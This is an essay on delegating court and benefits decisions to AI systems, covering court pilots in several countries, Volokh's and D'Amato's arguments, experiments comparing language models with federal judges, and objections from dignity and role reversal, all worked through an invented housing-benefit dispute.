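# Delegating judicial and governmental decisions to AI: who can steer a decision made by a machine

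## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Adjudication means deciding a dispute or claim by applying law to facts. Judges do it in courts, arbitrators under private agreements, and officials in benefits, tax and immigration offices. Courts and ministries in several countries now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work. At first they used it mostly to search and sort documents, but more recently they have used it to write text that can end up in a judgment. Delegation begins when a system's output settles, in law or in practice, something an official would otherwise have decided. Supporters hope for quicker and more consistent decisions. One of the main worries is control, because the people who build the system, the people who instruct it, the parties who address it and the official who signs its output may each be able to change the result.

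Much of what courts call AI involves no delegation. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026), which compares Brazil, China and the United States, sorts the uses into core judicial functions, court management, and dealings with the public. The difficult questions arise in the core functions, since software that transcribes a hearing or books a courtroom has little bearing on who wins.

### What a decision consists of

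The Indian legal commentary *artificial intelligence in trial courts India legal analysis*, from SCC Online, gives a conventional account of a judge's work. The judge organizes the facts, weighs the evidence, applies the law and writes a judgment with reasons, without which the decision is arbitrary. A benefits officer does the same work less formally.

In an invented case, an agency cuts Marta Lind's housing benefit because her brother has registered his car at her address, and the rules reduce the benefit when another adult "normally lives" in the home. Lind disputes the cut. She writes that her brother rents his own room in another town and sleeps on her sofa two or three nights a week when he works nearby.

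The officer handling the dispute has to find the facts by weighing Lind's letter against an email from her landlord, who claims to see the brother "all the time". She has to choose the rule and interpret it by deciding whether a person who stays three nights a week normally lives there. Then she applies her reading of the rule to the facts she has found and writes a letter with her reasons, so that Lind can see which point she lost on and appeal it.

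These steps are harder to separate than they look in the list, because an officer's reading of the rule determines which facts the officer looks for. An officer who takes "normally" to mean most nights will count nights, while one who takes it to mean having no other home will ask for the brother's lease. A proposal to give a machine "only the facts" or "only the writing" therefore usually gives it part of the other steps too.

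### Assisting, drafting and deciding

Delegation comes in degrees. At the lowest degree, the system assists by finding or summarising material, and the official still takes every step herself. South Korea's Supreme Court began piloting such a system in February 2026 to help judges and court staff find and review precedents, statutes and other legal materials, according to Financial News' *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System* (2026).

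At the next degree of delegation, the system drafts documents. Courts in Shenzhen, where 1,173 judges handle over 700,000 cases a year, introduced an AI system in 2023 that covers case filing, document review, hearings and document drafting. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), it cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. One of California's largest courts is testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that drafts rulings, mainly in civil cases (SUD.UA, *California Courts Are Testing an Artificial Intelligence System to Assist Judges*, 2026).

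At the highest degree of delegation, the system decides, meaning its output takes effect without any official adopting it. The American Arbitration Association has an AI arbitrator and Albania has an AI minister, but these job titles don't establish who makes the decision.

The degrees overlap. If the system leaves the brother's lease out of its summary of Lind's file, it has in effect found a fact, although everyone involved would describe its role as assisting. Drafting is also hard to classify, and was before AI. In Taiwan, drafting judgments is not officially part of a judge's assistant's job, but the Judicial Reform Foundation, a campaigning group, says it has become the core of some assistants' work and that some judges hand over all of their drafting (CNA, *司改會盼法官助理草擬裁判書制度化 改善司法過勞*, 2026). On that account, a language model that drafts judgments takes over work that some judges had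 already delegated.

The type of document also matters. Liu (2026), in *生成式人工智慧於司法文書撰擬之應用界限*, a Taiwanese master's thesis on the limits of AI drafting in courts, grades documents by how close they are to the core of judging. Liu would bar generative AI from fact-finding, applying the law and forming the judge's conviction. A machine could produce routine, highly standardised enforcement papers if a human gives final confirmation. For documents in between, Liu allows limited use if a person reviews the output, the court can trace it, and nobody enters non-public case material. This scheme fits the degrees of delegation well enough, since drafting an enforcement notice and drafting a criminal conviction involve the same degree of delegation but very different stakes.

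### Rules, scores and language models

"AI" in a courtroom can mean three different kinds of system, and people can influence each kind in different ways.

A program that applies fixed rules carries out steps that a person wrote in advance. If the law cuts housing benefit by a fifth for each additional adult, the program takes the number of adults from a field on a form, calculates the benefit and prints a letter. The same entries always produce the same answer, and a lawyer with access to the code can find the line responsible. The program cannot work out whether the brother lives with Lind, so somebody has to enter that as a 1 or a 0.

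A statistical score uses records of past cases to estimate how likely something is. A developer might collect 50,000 earlier claims that investigators had checked, and fit a formula that weights recorded features (how long the claim has run, how many people receive post at the address) to separate the claims that proved wrong from the others. The formula gives Lind's claim a score of 0.8. That figure describes households that resemble hers on those features, and is no evidence of where her brother slept. It also has no effect until someone picks a threshold, for example by ordering staff to stop payment on claims that score above 0.7. The best-known judicial example is COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Judges may take its output into account at sentencing, so the score assists the judge (Gentile, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the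 Crises of Judicial Power*).

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text that produces an answer from the text it is given. Gentile mentions a British judge who used ChatGPT for legal summaries and called it "jolly useful", and a Colombian judge who in January 2023 included his exchanges with it in a ruling on a child's right to health. A language model can take in Lind's letter, the landlord's email and the statute, and return a reasoned decision in good official prose. Nobody has to reduce the dispute to a 1 or a 0 first. Because the model works from the documents themselves, any sentence that someone gets into the file may affect the answer.

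The kind of system and the degree of delegation vary independently. A fixed-rule program can issue penalty notices without human review, while a language model may only search for precedents. News reports often confuse the two, and much of the fame of the Estonian "robot judge" described below comes from that confusion.

### One claim, five points of influence

Suppose the agency has a language model draft the decision in Lind's dispute for an officer to sign. People can affect what happens to her at five points.

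The developer, the organisation that builds the model, controls training, which happens long before the dispute exists. Its engineers choose a very large body of text and run a procedure that adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Staff and hired raters then judge sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Probably none of these people has housing benefit in mind. Training may still leave the model with a tendency, which nobody chose, to give official-looking documents more weight than handwritten letters, and this would affect every claim.

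The instructions are the standing text that sets out how the model should handle every case. The operator, here the benefits agency, writes them through its lawyers, policy staff or a contractor. One line might be, "Treat an adult with a vehicle registered at the address as living there unless the claimant proves otherwise." Lind will probably never see this line, which moves the burden of proof onto her and applies to every claimant in the country as soon as someone saves the file.

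The record is the material in Lind's own case, and the parties shape it. She sends her letter and the lease, the agency's investigator adds a note about the car, and the landlord provides his email. A caseworker also has some power over the record, because she chooses what to scan.

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the software draws one. The draft *y* comes from a distribution *p*(*y* | *s*, *r*; *θ*), where *θ* stands for the weights, which the developer sets through training; *s* for the instructions, which the operator writes; and *r* for the record, which the parties and the caseworker supply. Whoever runs the system can often get a different draft by running it again. If one draft favours Lind and the next goes against her, the person who picks between them has decided the case.

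The formula separates the instructions *s* from the record *r* more cleanly than the model does, because the model receives both as one continuous sequence of text. A judge can tell a statute from a litigant's letter by where each came from. Developers mark which text is instructions and which is record, and they train their models to give the instructions priority, but that priority is a learned tendency and can fail.

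Signing is a separate step from the formula. An officer receives the draft and may check it against the file, rewrite it, reject it or sign it after a glance. The decision is legally hers, but how far it is hers in practice depends on what she does with the draft before signing it. Where a system decides without an officer's signature, the operator who removed that step has taken over the officer's power to refuse.

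Steering means changing the system's decision through its training, instructions or record, or through the choice and use of its output. Steering can be legitimate. Lind's letter is supposed to change the outcome, and an agency has to tell its system what the law is. Steering becomes a problem when someone does it at a point where they have no right to, or where the other people concerned cannot see them.

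### What courts have delegated by 2026

Discussions of machine judges often cite court software in Estonia, Frankfurt and Taiwan. None of the three systems is a language model that decides cases on its own.

In March 2019, the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for a backlog of small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). The ministry denied it almost three years later. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), it called the article misleading and wrote that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition". The machine learning it was developing was for transcribing hearings and anonymising decisions.

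Estonia does have a heavily automated procedure for payment orders. A creditor can apply for an order requiring a debtor to pay a definite sum of up to €8,000, and the order can be issued if the debtor raises no substantial objection. One court department, in Haapsalu, handles the domestic applications, which by the ministry's estimate make up about half of all civil cases in the country. Software tracks the deadlines and generates and sends the documents, which need no signature when generated automatically. On the ministry's 2022 account, a human still decides, since court officials carry out the procedure and full automation is a possibility for the future. According to an undated country report from IDEAL, a project on digital tools in the enforcement of judgments, a judge or an assistant judge may issue an order, but the information system may also issue it automatically once someone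 or something has verified the statutory conditions, so a human does not necessarily decide.

Either way, the procedure involves very little judging. *Effective Protection of Consumers by the UCTD in Order for Payment Procedure* (Kalamees and Sein, 2020) describes it as highly formal, usually with no substantial assessment of evidence, and says creditors use it very frequently against consumers. After a large number of applications revealed lenders who had ignored the principles of responsible lending, Estonian judges concluded that the procedure does not suit consumer credit, and the courts stopped processing such orders in payday-loan cases (ERR News, *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*). Fast processing worked as long as nobody needed to examine the basis of the claim. Estonia therefore gives both enthusiasts and critics only weak evidence about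 what happens when a machine handles a dispute like Lind's.

Frankfurt's local court has a system called Frauke for air passengers' compensation claims over late or cancelled flights. These claims are numerous and similar, each involving a flight, a distance, a delay and a sum that European law fixes in advance. In the neighbouring state of North Rhine-Westphalia, Cologne's local court alone had 37,300 such claims, according to a written question in the state parliament, the Landtag NRW, which also asked how many judges were responsible for them. In Frankfurt a human decides, because Article 92 of the German constitution entrusts judicial power to judges, and no text from Frauke can become a judgment until a judge adopts it. But this legal requirement doesn't establish how much of a judgment's wording the judge has thought about.

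Taiwan went furthest towards using AI-written text in criminal judgments, then stopped. In August 2023 the Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, announced a drafting system trained on rulings from 1996 to 2021. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that month that the judge would first enter whether the defendant was guilty, whether he had confessed, which provisions applied and whether there was enough evidence of a crime, and only then ask for a draft. *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, a note by the law firm Winkler Partners, adds that the judge could adopt or change the draft, and that the pilot covered only drink-driving and assisting fraud.

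Under this design, the judge decides the verdict before the system drafts any text, which protects her from being swayed by a fluent draft. But the reasons then come from a system that had no part in reaching the verdict. Unless the judge rewrites them, the defendant gets the reasons usually given for such convictions, which may not be why this judge convicted him.

The Taiwan Bar Association, the Judicial Reform Foundation and others soon objected. In September the Taipei Times (2023) reported that they wanted the Judicial Yuan to explain its safeguards against error and bias before it used the system, and that it already planned to extend the system to civil suits over traffic accidents. The Judicial Yuan put the system on hold, as Liu records, and its *Policy Plans for 2026* list no AI drafting system. Its current guidelines treat AI as an auxiliary tool for retrieval, summaries and workflow,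 and require judges to weigh evidence, find facts, apply the law and pass sentence themselves, according to the Central News Agency report *正確使用AI 司法機關推模型指引規範* (蘇, 2026).

Taiwanese officials are still interested in machine drafting. About 82 judges have attended a course at the Taichung District Court on AI tools for summarising cases, analysing evidence and drafting opinions (NOWnews' *從「卷宗山」到數據雲 台中地院研習AI司法數位轉型*). The justice ministry, whose work includes prosecution and probation, started building its own language model in June 2026. Its planned uses include writing first drafts for large classes of repetitive cases, though people would keep final judgment and responsibility (聯合新聞網's *法務部啟動主權AI計畫 鄭銘謙：聰明還須要可以信任*).

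## The case for machine judges, and the objection that judging needs a human

In nearly all of these courts, a person still makes the decision, at least officially. Some legal scholars think courts should one day stop requiring this. They claim machines would decide cheaply and quickly, treat like cases alike, ignore bribes and sympathy, and make decisions that others can reproduce and check. They would allow machines to decide only if the decisions were at least as good as those of the people replaced. Most of the argument is about this condition, because a decision can have all of these advantages and still be wrong.

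The idea of machine judges is much older than language models. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, imagined a computer loaded with every constitution, statute and precedent of a jurisdiction. An operator would type in the facts of a dispute and the computer would return a number. A positive number would mean the plaintiff wins and a negative number would mean the defendant wins. A number close to zero, such as 0.0037, would mean the law is almost evenly divided. To build the system, researchers would code the facts of thousands of reported cases and mark each case +1 if the plaintiff had won and −1 if the defendant had. A regression would then measure which group of cases the new facts fit more closely.

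D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, was mainly interested in legal theory. He assumed that someone had found a procedure for settling even the hardest cases from existing law, and that the computer would leave no room for discretion. He wanted to know what anyone would lose by letting a computer announce the result if the law dictated it in every case. A language model satisfies neither assumption, but his list of gains and losses still covers much of the later debate.

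### Cost and queues

In private arbitration the parties pay for the arbitrator, so replacing the human with an AI could save them money. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, claim that their AI arbitrator, Arbitrus, cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000 and performs as well as a human. They are selling Arbitrus, so although a customer can check the price before signing, the claim about quality needs independent evidence.

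The saving is less obvious in public courts. D'Amato pointed out that the parties there don't pay the judge, and that small claims typically depend on disputed facts, which his computer could not determine. In Lind's case, which also depends on disputed facts, a machine could read the file in seconds, but somebody would still have to find out where her brother sleeps.

D'Amato expected much of the benefit to come before trial. A lawyer could type in the facts her client hoped to prove, and then the facts the other side might prove. If her client won on both sets, the other side would have no reason to continue the case. This benefit comes from consistency, since it depends on both sides getting the same number from the same facts.

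Cheaper judging would also not address most unmet legal need. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025), the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites a 2019 survey in which 49% of respondents had had a legal problem in the previous two years. Fewer than a third of those with a problem had sought advice about it. She attributes this to the price of lawyers, their scarcity in some areas, the difficulty of reaching a court, and justice systems that intimidate people. A faster judge would help people who are waiting for a decision, but many people with legal problems never reach a court.

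D'Amato proposed starting machine judging with preliminary questions, such as whether a court has jurisdiction and which state's law applies. The side with the weaker case gains by arguing over these endlessly, and the other side has to reply. He thought an ordinary person would prefer a cheap and prompt answer to these questions over a right one, but that someone on trial for his life would prefer the right one. The value of the savings therefore depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

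### Like cases, bribes and prejudice

D'Amato's computer treats like cases alike because he defined it that way. A language model doesn't do so automatically because its software generates each draft by random sampling, though an operator can fix the random choices. Even then, decisions are consistent only within one model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five advanced AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether a business should break a contract when it gets a more profitable offer and can fully compensate the other side. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

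The models were asked for advice, so their answers don't establish how they would rule in court. But the answers suggest that a ministry choosing one model for all its courts could settle a contested legal question without noticing. Human judges differ too, so a litigant's result depends partly on which judge she gets. A single model would remove that luck, but also the chance that a second judge notices what the first one missed.

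D'Amato acknowledged that consistency would keep the law from changing, because his computer would decide every new case as courts had decided the old ones. He relied on legislatures to change the rules, and suggested that a higher court could review every result between −0.05 and 0.05, where the precedents were nearly balanced.

The claim about bribes and favouritism is stronger. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the best-known modern defence of machine judges, UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) points out that judges may favour charismatic people, lawyers who are their friends or campaign donors, and litigants with sympathetic but legally irrelevant life stories. Judges may also want a promotion. A model has no career and no bank account, so nobody can bribe it in the ordinary sense. Someone could still bribe a contractor who edits its instructions, and that one bribe would affect every case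 the model decides.

Prejudice is harder to remove because a model can learn it. In *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?*, Mystal (2026) argues that AI justice will be just as biased as real judges, since it can only return what racist institutions have put into it. D'Amato thought that a computer would have no bias unless someone programmed it in. That was a reasonable belief about a program in which people choose every variable, although his regression would also have picked up bias from past decisions. Nobody chooses the variables in a language model. Mystal's conclusion still goes too far, because developers can test for bias and train against some of it, and the resulting model could be more or less biased than a given court.

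### Replay and audit

An agency that keeps the model, the instructions, the case record and the random seed can run Lind's case again and get the same decision. More usefully, it can change one detail, such as her nationality or the landlord's name, and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can do this with a human judge, because the judge remembers the first hearing.

Each session with a model through its programming interface starts with no memory of the others. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) randomly assigned different versions of a scenario to separate sessions, as a medical trial assigns patients, and compared the answers. He collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. An auditor could apply the same method to a system that decides benefit claims.

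The auditor needs access to the system, however. Mystal objects that these systems are closed commercial products, that their owners can change them in secret, and that nobody can examine their reasoning on appeal. An agency could require access in its contract, but it must do so before it buys, and the provider may later withdraw the version that made the decision.

Replaying a case also shows what a system does but not why. The reasons in a model's opinion may have little to do with how it reached the result, and Posner, whose experiments are described below, counts this among the main obstacles to machine judges. Volokh agrees but thinks the same problem applies to people, since judges often can't tell with confidence why they believed one witness over another. He also expects the public to demand written reasons from a machine on points that human judges now settle in one line. His argument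 seems right, though incomplete. With those written reasons, an agency would have more text to check and could also rerun the case, which together may be more useful than a sincere explanation from a judge who is mistaken about her own motives.

### Volokh's test

Volokh named his test of whether a machine is good enough after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, assesses the work without knowing who or what produced it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to beat the best judges, because no state can staff its courts with them alone.

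Volokh asks the panel which opinion persuades them, not which is correct, because experts disagree about correctness and he wants a test that works anyway. He reasons that if an opinion persuades an evaluator, she now believes its result is right, so it would be odd for her to add that its author is bad at judging. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) reports a lecture in which he said it would be hard to explain preferring judges whose work had proved worse.

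Persuasion also gives him a design for the machine. Let *R* be the set of results open in a case. For each result *r*, the program writes the most persuasive opinion it can, *M*(*r*), and estimates how persuasive that opinion is, *P*(*M*(*r*)). It then picks the result with the highest estimate:

*r*\* = argmax over *r* in *R* of *P*(*M*(*r*))

In Lind's dispute, the program would write one opinion restoring her benefit and another confirming the cut, score both, and issue the higher-scoring one.

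Volokh would introduce such a program gradually, first having it draft opinions for judges to check. If the judges almost never had to change its drafts, the court would let it decide alone, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner once it trusts her work. He expects this to happen first in arbitration, because the parties can agree to it, and he thinks most American courts would need a constitutional change. He treats hacking and the exploitation of glitches as the main practical worry, and requires adequate protection against both.

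The analogy with people fails at promotion, because a firm that promotes a careless associate gets one careless partner, while a court that promotes a flawed program gets the same mistake in every case of that kind. Ten test cases may not reveal the flaw. If a program mishandles a type of case that makes up 5% of the court's work, ten cases drawn at random will include none of that type with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A longer test would help, but it would still not reproduce a real docket, where lawyers have a reason to learn what persuades the program.

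Volokh uses a different test for questions of fact, since a persuasive account of what happened can be false. The program and several human judges would watch recorded testimony in cases where the organisers know the truth. Lind's dispute is mostly about facts, such as where a brother slept, that organisers could rarely know for certain. Volokh admits that cases with a known answer don't fully represent the others, but he replies that if a program matched human judges on the clear cases, there would be no special reason to distrust it on the unclear ones. That is plausible when both get the same evidence, but a court's file is often incomplete, and a human judge who notices a gap can send someone to ask about it.

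### Two experiments with federal judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School compared models with judges by giving the models problems that American federal judges had decided in earlier studies.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. The underlying case came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The materials had four versions, each combining a more or less sympathetic portrayal of the defendant with a lower-court decision that either agreed or conflicted with precedent. A judge who simply follows the law should rule according to precedent, regardless of how sympathetically the defendant is portrayed.

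OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved like the law students in the original study. Precedent strongly affected its rulings and sympathy did not. The 31 federal judges in that study had shown the opposite pattern, and their rulings varied with the portrayal of the defendant. Posner and Saran then rewrote their prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, with little success.

This comparison includes little evidence about human judges. If each of the 31 judges read one of the four versions, only about eight read each version, and all of them decided the same unusual case. Posner himself later described the effect of sympathy on the judges as one "at the margins", according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of his April 2026 lecture.

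The second experiment, which Posner and Saran published as *Silicon Formalism*, used a newer model, GPT-5, and a larger group of 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* summarises the design. A driver gives a friend a lift and injures him in an accident, and the court has to decide which state's law applies. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule might require the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might require it to weigh the importance of each state's connections with the parties and the accident.

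GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of its decisions, compared with 52% for the judges. According to a passage from the paper quoted in a Hacker News comment, the judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If the judges were choosing between the laws of two states, they did about as well as a coin toss would have. That result covers only one technical question, in choice of law. D'Amato proposed in 1977 that machine judging should start in that area, and this evidence supports his choice. In both experiments, though, the researchers supplied the facts. Neither model had to decide whether a witness, such as a landlord, was telling the truth, so the results apply only to the part of Lind's case that comes after someone has established where her brother lives.

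### When departing from the rule is an error

Posner and Saran don't conclude that the models are better judges. Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, quotes their first paper, which calls the judges' apparent weakness a strength. Judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad moral, social or policy outcome, and a model that always follows the rule cannot.

Their evidence for this is that GPT-4o decided like the students. Unless students are better judges than professionals, they argue, GPT must be worse than the professionals. Posner repeated the point in his lecture by asking whether anyone would want law students as judges. The inference is weak because students make poor judges for many reasons, such as never having run a trial, and being unmoved by a defendant's charm may not be one of them. Experts can differ from novices because they have picked up bad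 habits, not only because they have learned something.

A better argument comes from a case D'Amato discusses. In *Wilcox v. Wilcox* (1965), a passenger from Wisconsin had been in a car accident in Nebraska. Wisconsin precedent required the court to apply the law of the place of the accident, and under Nebraska law the passenger would probably have recovered nothing. But the driver, the passenger and the insurer were all from Wisconsin, and the state's supreme court saw no reason to apply Nebraska's law. It overruled the old cases and applied Wisconsin law. Before the ruling, a program scored on its agreement with precedent would have marked this decision as an error.

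The example supports only some departures. A state supreme court has the authority to overrule its own precedents, and it gave a public reason that later courts could follow or reject. A trial judge who quietly reaches the result she likes lacks that authority and gives no such reason. D'Amato also suspected that *Wilcox* was unfair to the insurer, which may have set its premiums assuming that accidents in other states would fall under those states' stricter law.

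The judges' rulings in the war-crimes experiment are harder to defend on these grounds, because a judge would have to explain why a sympathetic defendant deserves a better answer to the same legal question than an unsympathetic one. The judges' motives in the choice-of-law experiment are less clear. The report of Posner's lecture mentions inconsistent outcomes and says that the judges "occasionally" made factual or legal errors. If plain mistakes were only occasional, something else explains many of the wrong answers, perhaps in part a sense of fairness. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the earlier result revealed either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. An experiment can establish that sympathy changed a ruling, but whether it should have depends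 on what law is for. Posner and Saran likewise write that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes in legal philosophy.

Posner's explanation for the models' behaviour is that they learn from what he calls the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out the motives and pressures behind the decisions. If he is right, a model will apply the law as judges claim to apply it, which many litigants might consider an improvement.

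### A judges' exam in Poland

In the American experiments, the models only had to reach a result on tidy facts. Language models did much worse in a Polish study that required more of them. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership take an official exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, after the human candidates had finished. The researchers didn't know the questions in advance, kept to the same time limits, and submitted what their software produced in a single pass, which the official examiners marked.

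The first part had 50 multiple-choice questions. The software searched a collection of statutes and past rulings before answering. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40% because request limits let it finish only 30 questions, of which it got 20 right. The examiners were unimpressed and thought a person with all the legal provisions at hand would have scored perfectly.

In the second part, candidates had two hours to write a reasoned judgment from a set of facts. No model passed. Karp and colleagues report that the models invented content, cited legal provisions incorrectly and made weak logical arguments. Before the exam, the models had done better on a narrower task, the kind of checking a clerk might do. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an appeal met the formal requirements, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body.

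All three models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the failure is poor evidence of what a current model could do on the same exam. It is still a reason to be cautious about the kind of test that supporters cite, because anyone who had seen only the multiple-choice results would have expected at least one model to come close to passing the whole exam.

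Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the written judgments using the official marking criteria, and its grades often diverged from the examiners'. This matters for Volokh's design because his program picks a result by estimating how persuasive experts will find each of its opinions. If the estimate is poor, the program will choose the wrong result and write a confident opinion for it. Newer models may grade better, but a court would have to test how well a model grades opinions separately from how well it writes them.

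### Whether a correct verdict can still wrong someone

Suppose these problems disappear. Lind's brother does live with her, and the machine finds this out, applies the rule as the best judge would, and gives clear reasons for cutting her benefit. Some critics believe it has still wronged her.

One version of this objection is about dignity. The state is taking money from Lind, and on this view it owes her a hearing from someone who can understand what the money means to her. A machine can answer every point in her letter without anyone having listened to her. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist whose work prompted part of D'Amato's article, held a similar view about tasks that demand wisdom.

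Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They think that whoever judges a person should be someone who could stand in that person's place. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), a later argument against AI judges, cites their paper as sharing its intuition. The officer who rules on Lind's claim could lose her own job, apply for the same benefit and have to explain a brother on the sofa. This gives her a reason to judge others as she would want them to judge her. It also makes the decision one between citizens who live under the same law. A model can't lose its home, so it has no such stake in the rule, however accurate its output.

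However, judges rarely stand in that place. D'Amato mentions a public belief that judges can't free themselves from their privileged class position, and Mystal makes a similar complaint about white juries judging Black defendants. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely ever to claim housing benefit. Defenders of role reversal can answer that the possibility of changing places matters more than its likelihood, because the possibility makes judge and claimant equals before the law. But if the possibility is remote enough, it can hardly help the judge understand Lind's situation, and the argument has to rest on equality alone.

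Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh quotes, doubt that a machine can follow a rule. They draw on Wittgenstein's view that following a rule means taking part in a shared social practice and caring about getting it right. On this account, a machine has had no childhood in which to learn the practice, so even a correct verdict from it would only match the result of a judgment, without being one.

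Satterthwaite, a special rapporteur, reads the right to an independent and impartial tribunal as including access to a human judge. The right appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the UN committee that interprets the Covenant treats it as absolute, so if she is correct, states can't give up human judges to shorten queues. But special rapporteurs are independent experts, and her reading doesn't bind states. The Covenant requires a "competent, independent and impartial" tribunal but doesn't explicitly require its members to be human, though its drafters in the 1960s had little reason to consider any alternative.

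Parts of her report suggest a case for human judges that doesn't depend on dignity. Under the UN principles she quotes, judicial independence means deciding without improper influence "from any quarter". She warns that using AI often transfers power, and that a handful of companies in a minority of states control the technology. A court that relies on these companies' systems may have trouble proving that it is independent of the companies.

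Her phrase "access to a human judge" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a human must decide every case, which would rule out fully automatic orders like those Estonia's information system may issue. Or it could mean that a machine may decide first if the person can then take the case to a human. Lind would have very different rights under the two readings, especially if an appeal costs money or she has to live on the reduced benefit while she waits.

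### Replies to the objection

Volokh's main reply is that machine judges should be evaluated by their output. He imagines two of them. Hal applies legal rules step by step, while Robby generates millions of possible opinions and filters them by comparing each with the precedents. If Robby's opinions persuade a panel more often, Volokh would appoint Robby, even though only Hal follows rules in the ordinary sense. He likewise thinks a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility are valuable because they help to produce fair and sound results, and that a machine that produced such results without them would be good enough.

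This is a strong answer to Kerr and Mathen. If applying a rule well requires growing up among people, the lack of that upbringing should show in the opinions, and the panel would notice. It is a much weaker answer to the objection from dignity, which already grants that the result is correct. Volokh acknowledges in a footnote that his approach is a form of utilitarianism about how to choose judges. He compares it to a philosophy department full of Kantians, which might still choose its hiring procedure by asking which one gets it the best Kantians. But Lind, unlike a job candidate, may have a claim to a particular procedure. Someone who thinks the state owes her a hearing will not accept a better result in its place.

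Supporters of machine judges can also appeal to the right to a fair hearing, which, as Satterthwaite sets it out, includes a hearing without unreasonable delay. If Lind waits two years on a reduced benefit for a human to hear her, the state has failed her in a different way. D'Amato had made this kind of argument for psychotherapy by computer, because he thought most people's real choice was between a program and no therapy. He didn't think the argument carried over to courts, since litigants don't have to pay for the judge. It might carry over where the queue is long enough, although a government could also hire more judges.

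Arbel's work answers a narrower form of the objection, that only a person who has lived among other people can know what they consider reasonable. He repeated three published studies of ordinary people's legal judgments with language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced patterns that legal textbooks don't predict. When judging negligence, the models, like the human participants, gave more weight to whether someone had behaved as others do than to a comparison of costs and benefits. They also rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair, which was closer to the view of ordinary consumers than to that of elite lawyers.

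This matters for a phrase like "normally lives". A judge who interprets it alone in her office is guessing how other people use the words, and a model may guess better. Arbel found that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at measuring how much each one matters, so a model could still get a close case wrong. He wants judges to consult the model as they would a dictionary and justify any departure from the ordinary view, rather than let it decide. Lind would then still have a human judge, who had checked her intuitions against those of people more like Lind. But knowing how ordinary people would judge Lind is different from having one of them judge her, and Arbel's experiments can't show that the difference is unimportant.

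Close cases give Posner another reason to keep human judges. When the arguments are evenly balanced, there may be no correct verdict for a machine to find, and somebody has to choose. In his lecture he said he would want "a human to flip the coin", because people could then argue about the result. D'Amato's proposal would have had a similar effect by sending cases that his computer scored between −0.05 and 0.05 to a higher court. But a language model can write equally confident prose for an easy case and a close one, so a court that wanted to reserve close cases for people would first need a reliable way to find them.

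## The argument that whoever can talk to the machine decides

Posner would want a human to flip the coin in an evenly balanced case. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage from the 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* in which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT uses the same image. Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions, and can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than the most patient person, but that people ought not to give them such tasks. He accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but objected that it would do so on a basis no human should accept, and that nobody knew how to make a computer wise.

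John McCarthy of Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory thought the book was moralising. He is usually credited with asking what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. The question challenges anyone who thinks computers should not judge to name that knowledge. But it also implies that somebody tells the computer what a judge knows, and whoever does so has some power over its judgments. Neither man developed this point, and neither mentions machine judges in the letters they exchanged that April.

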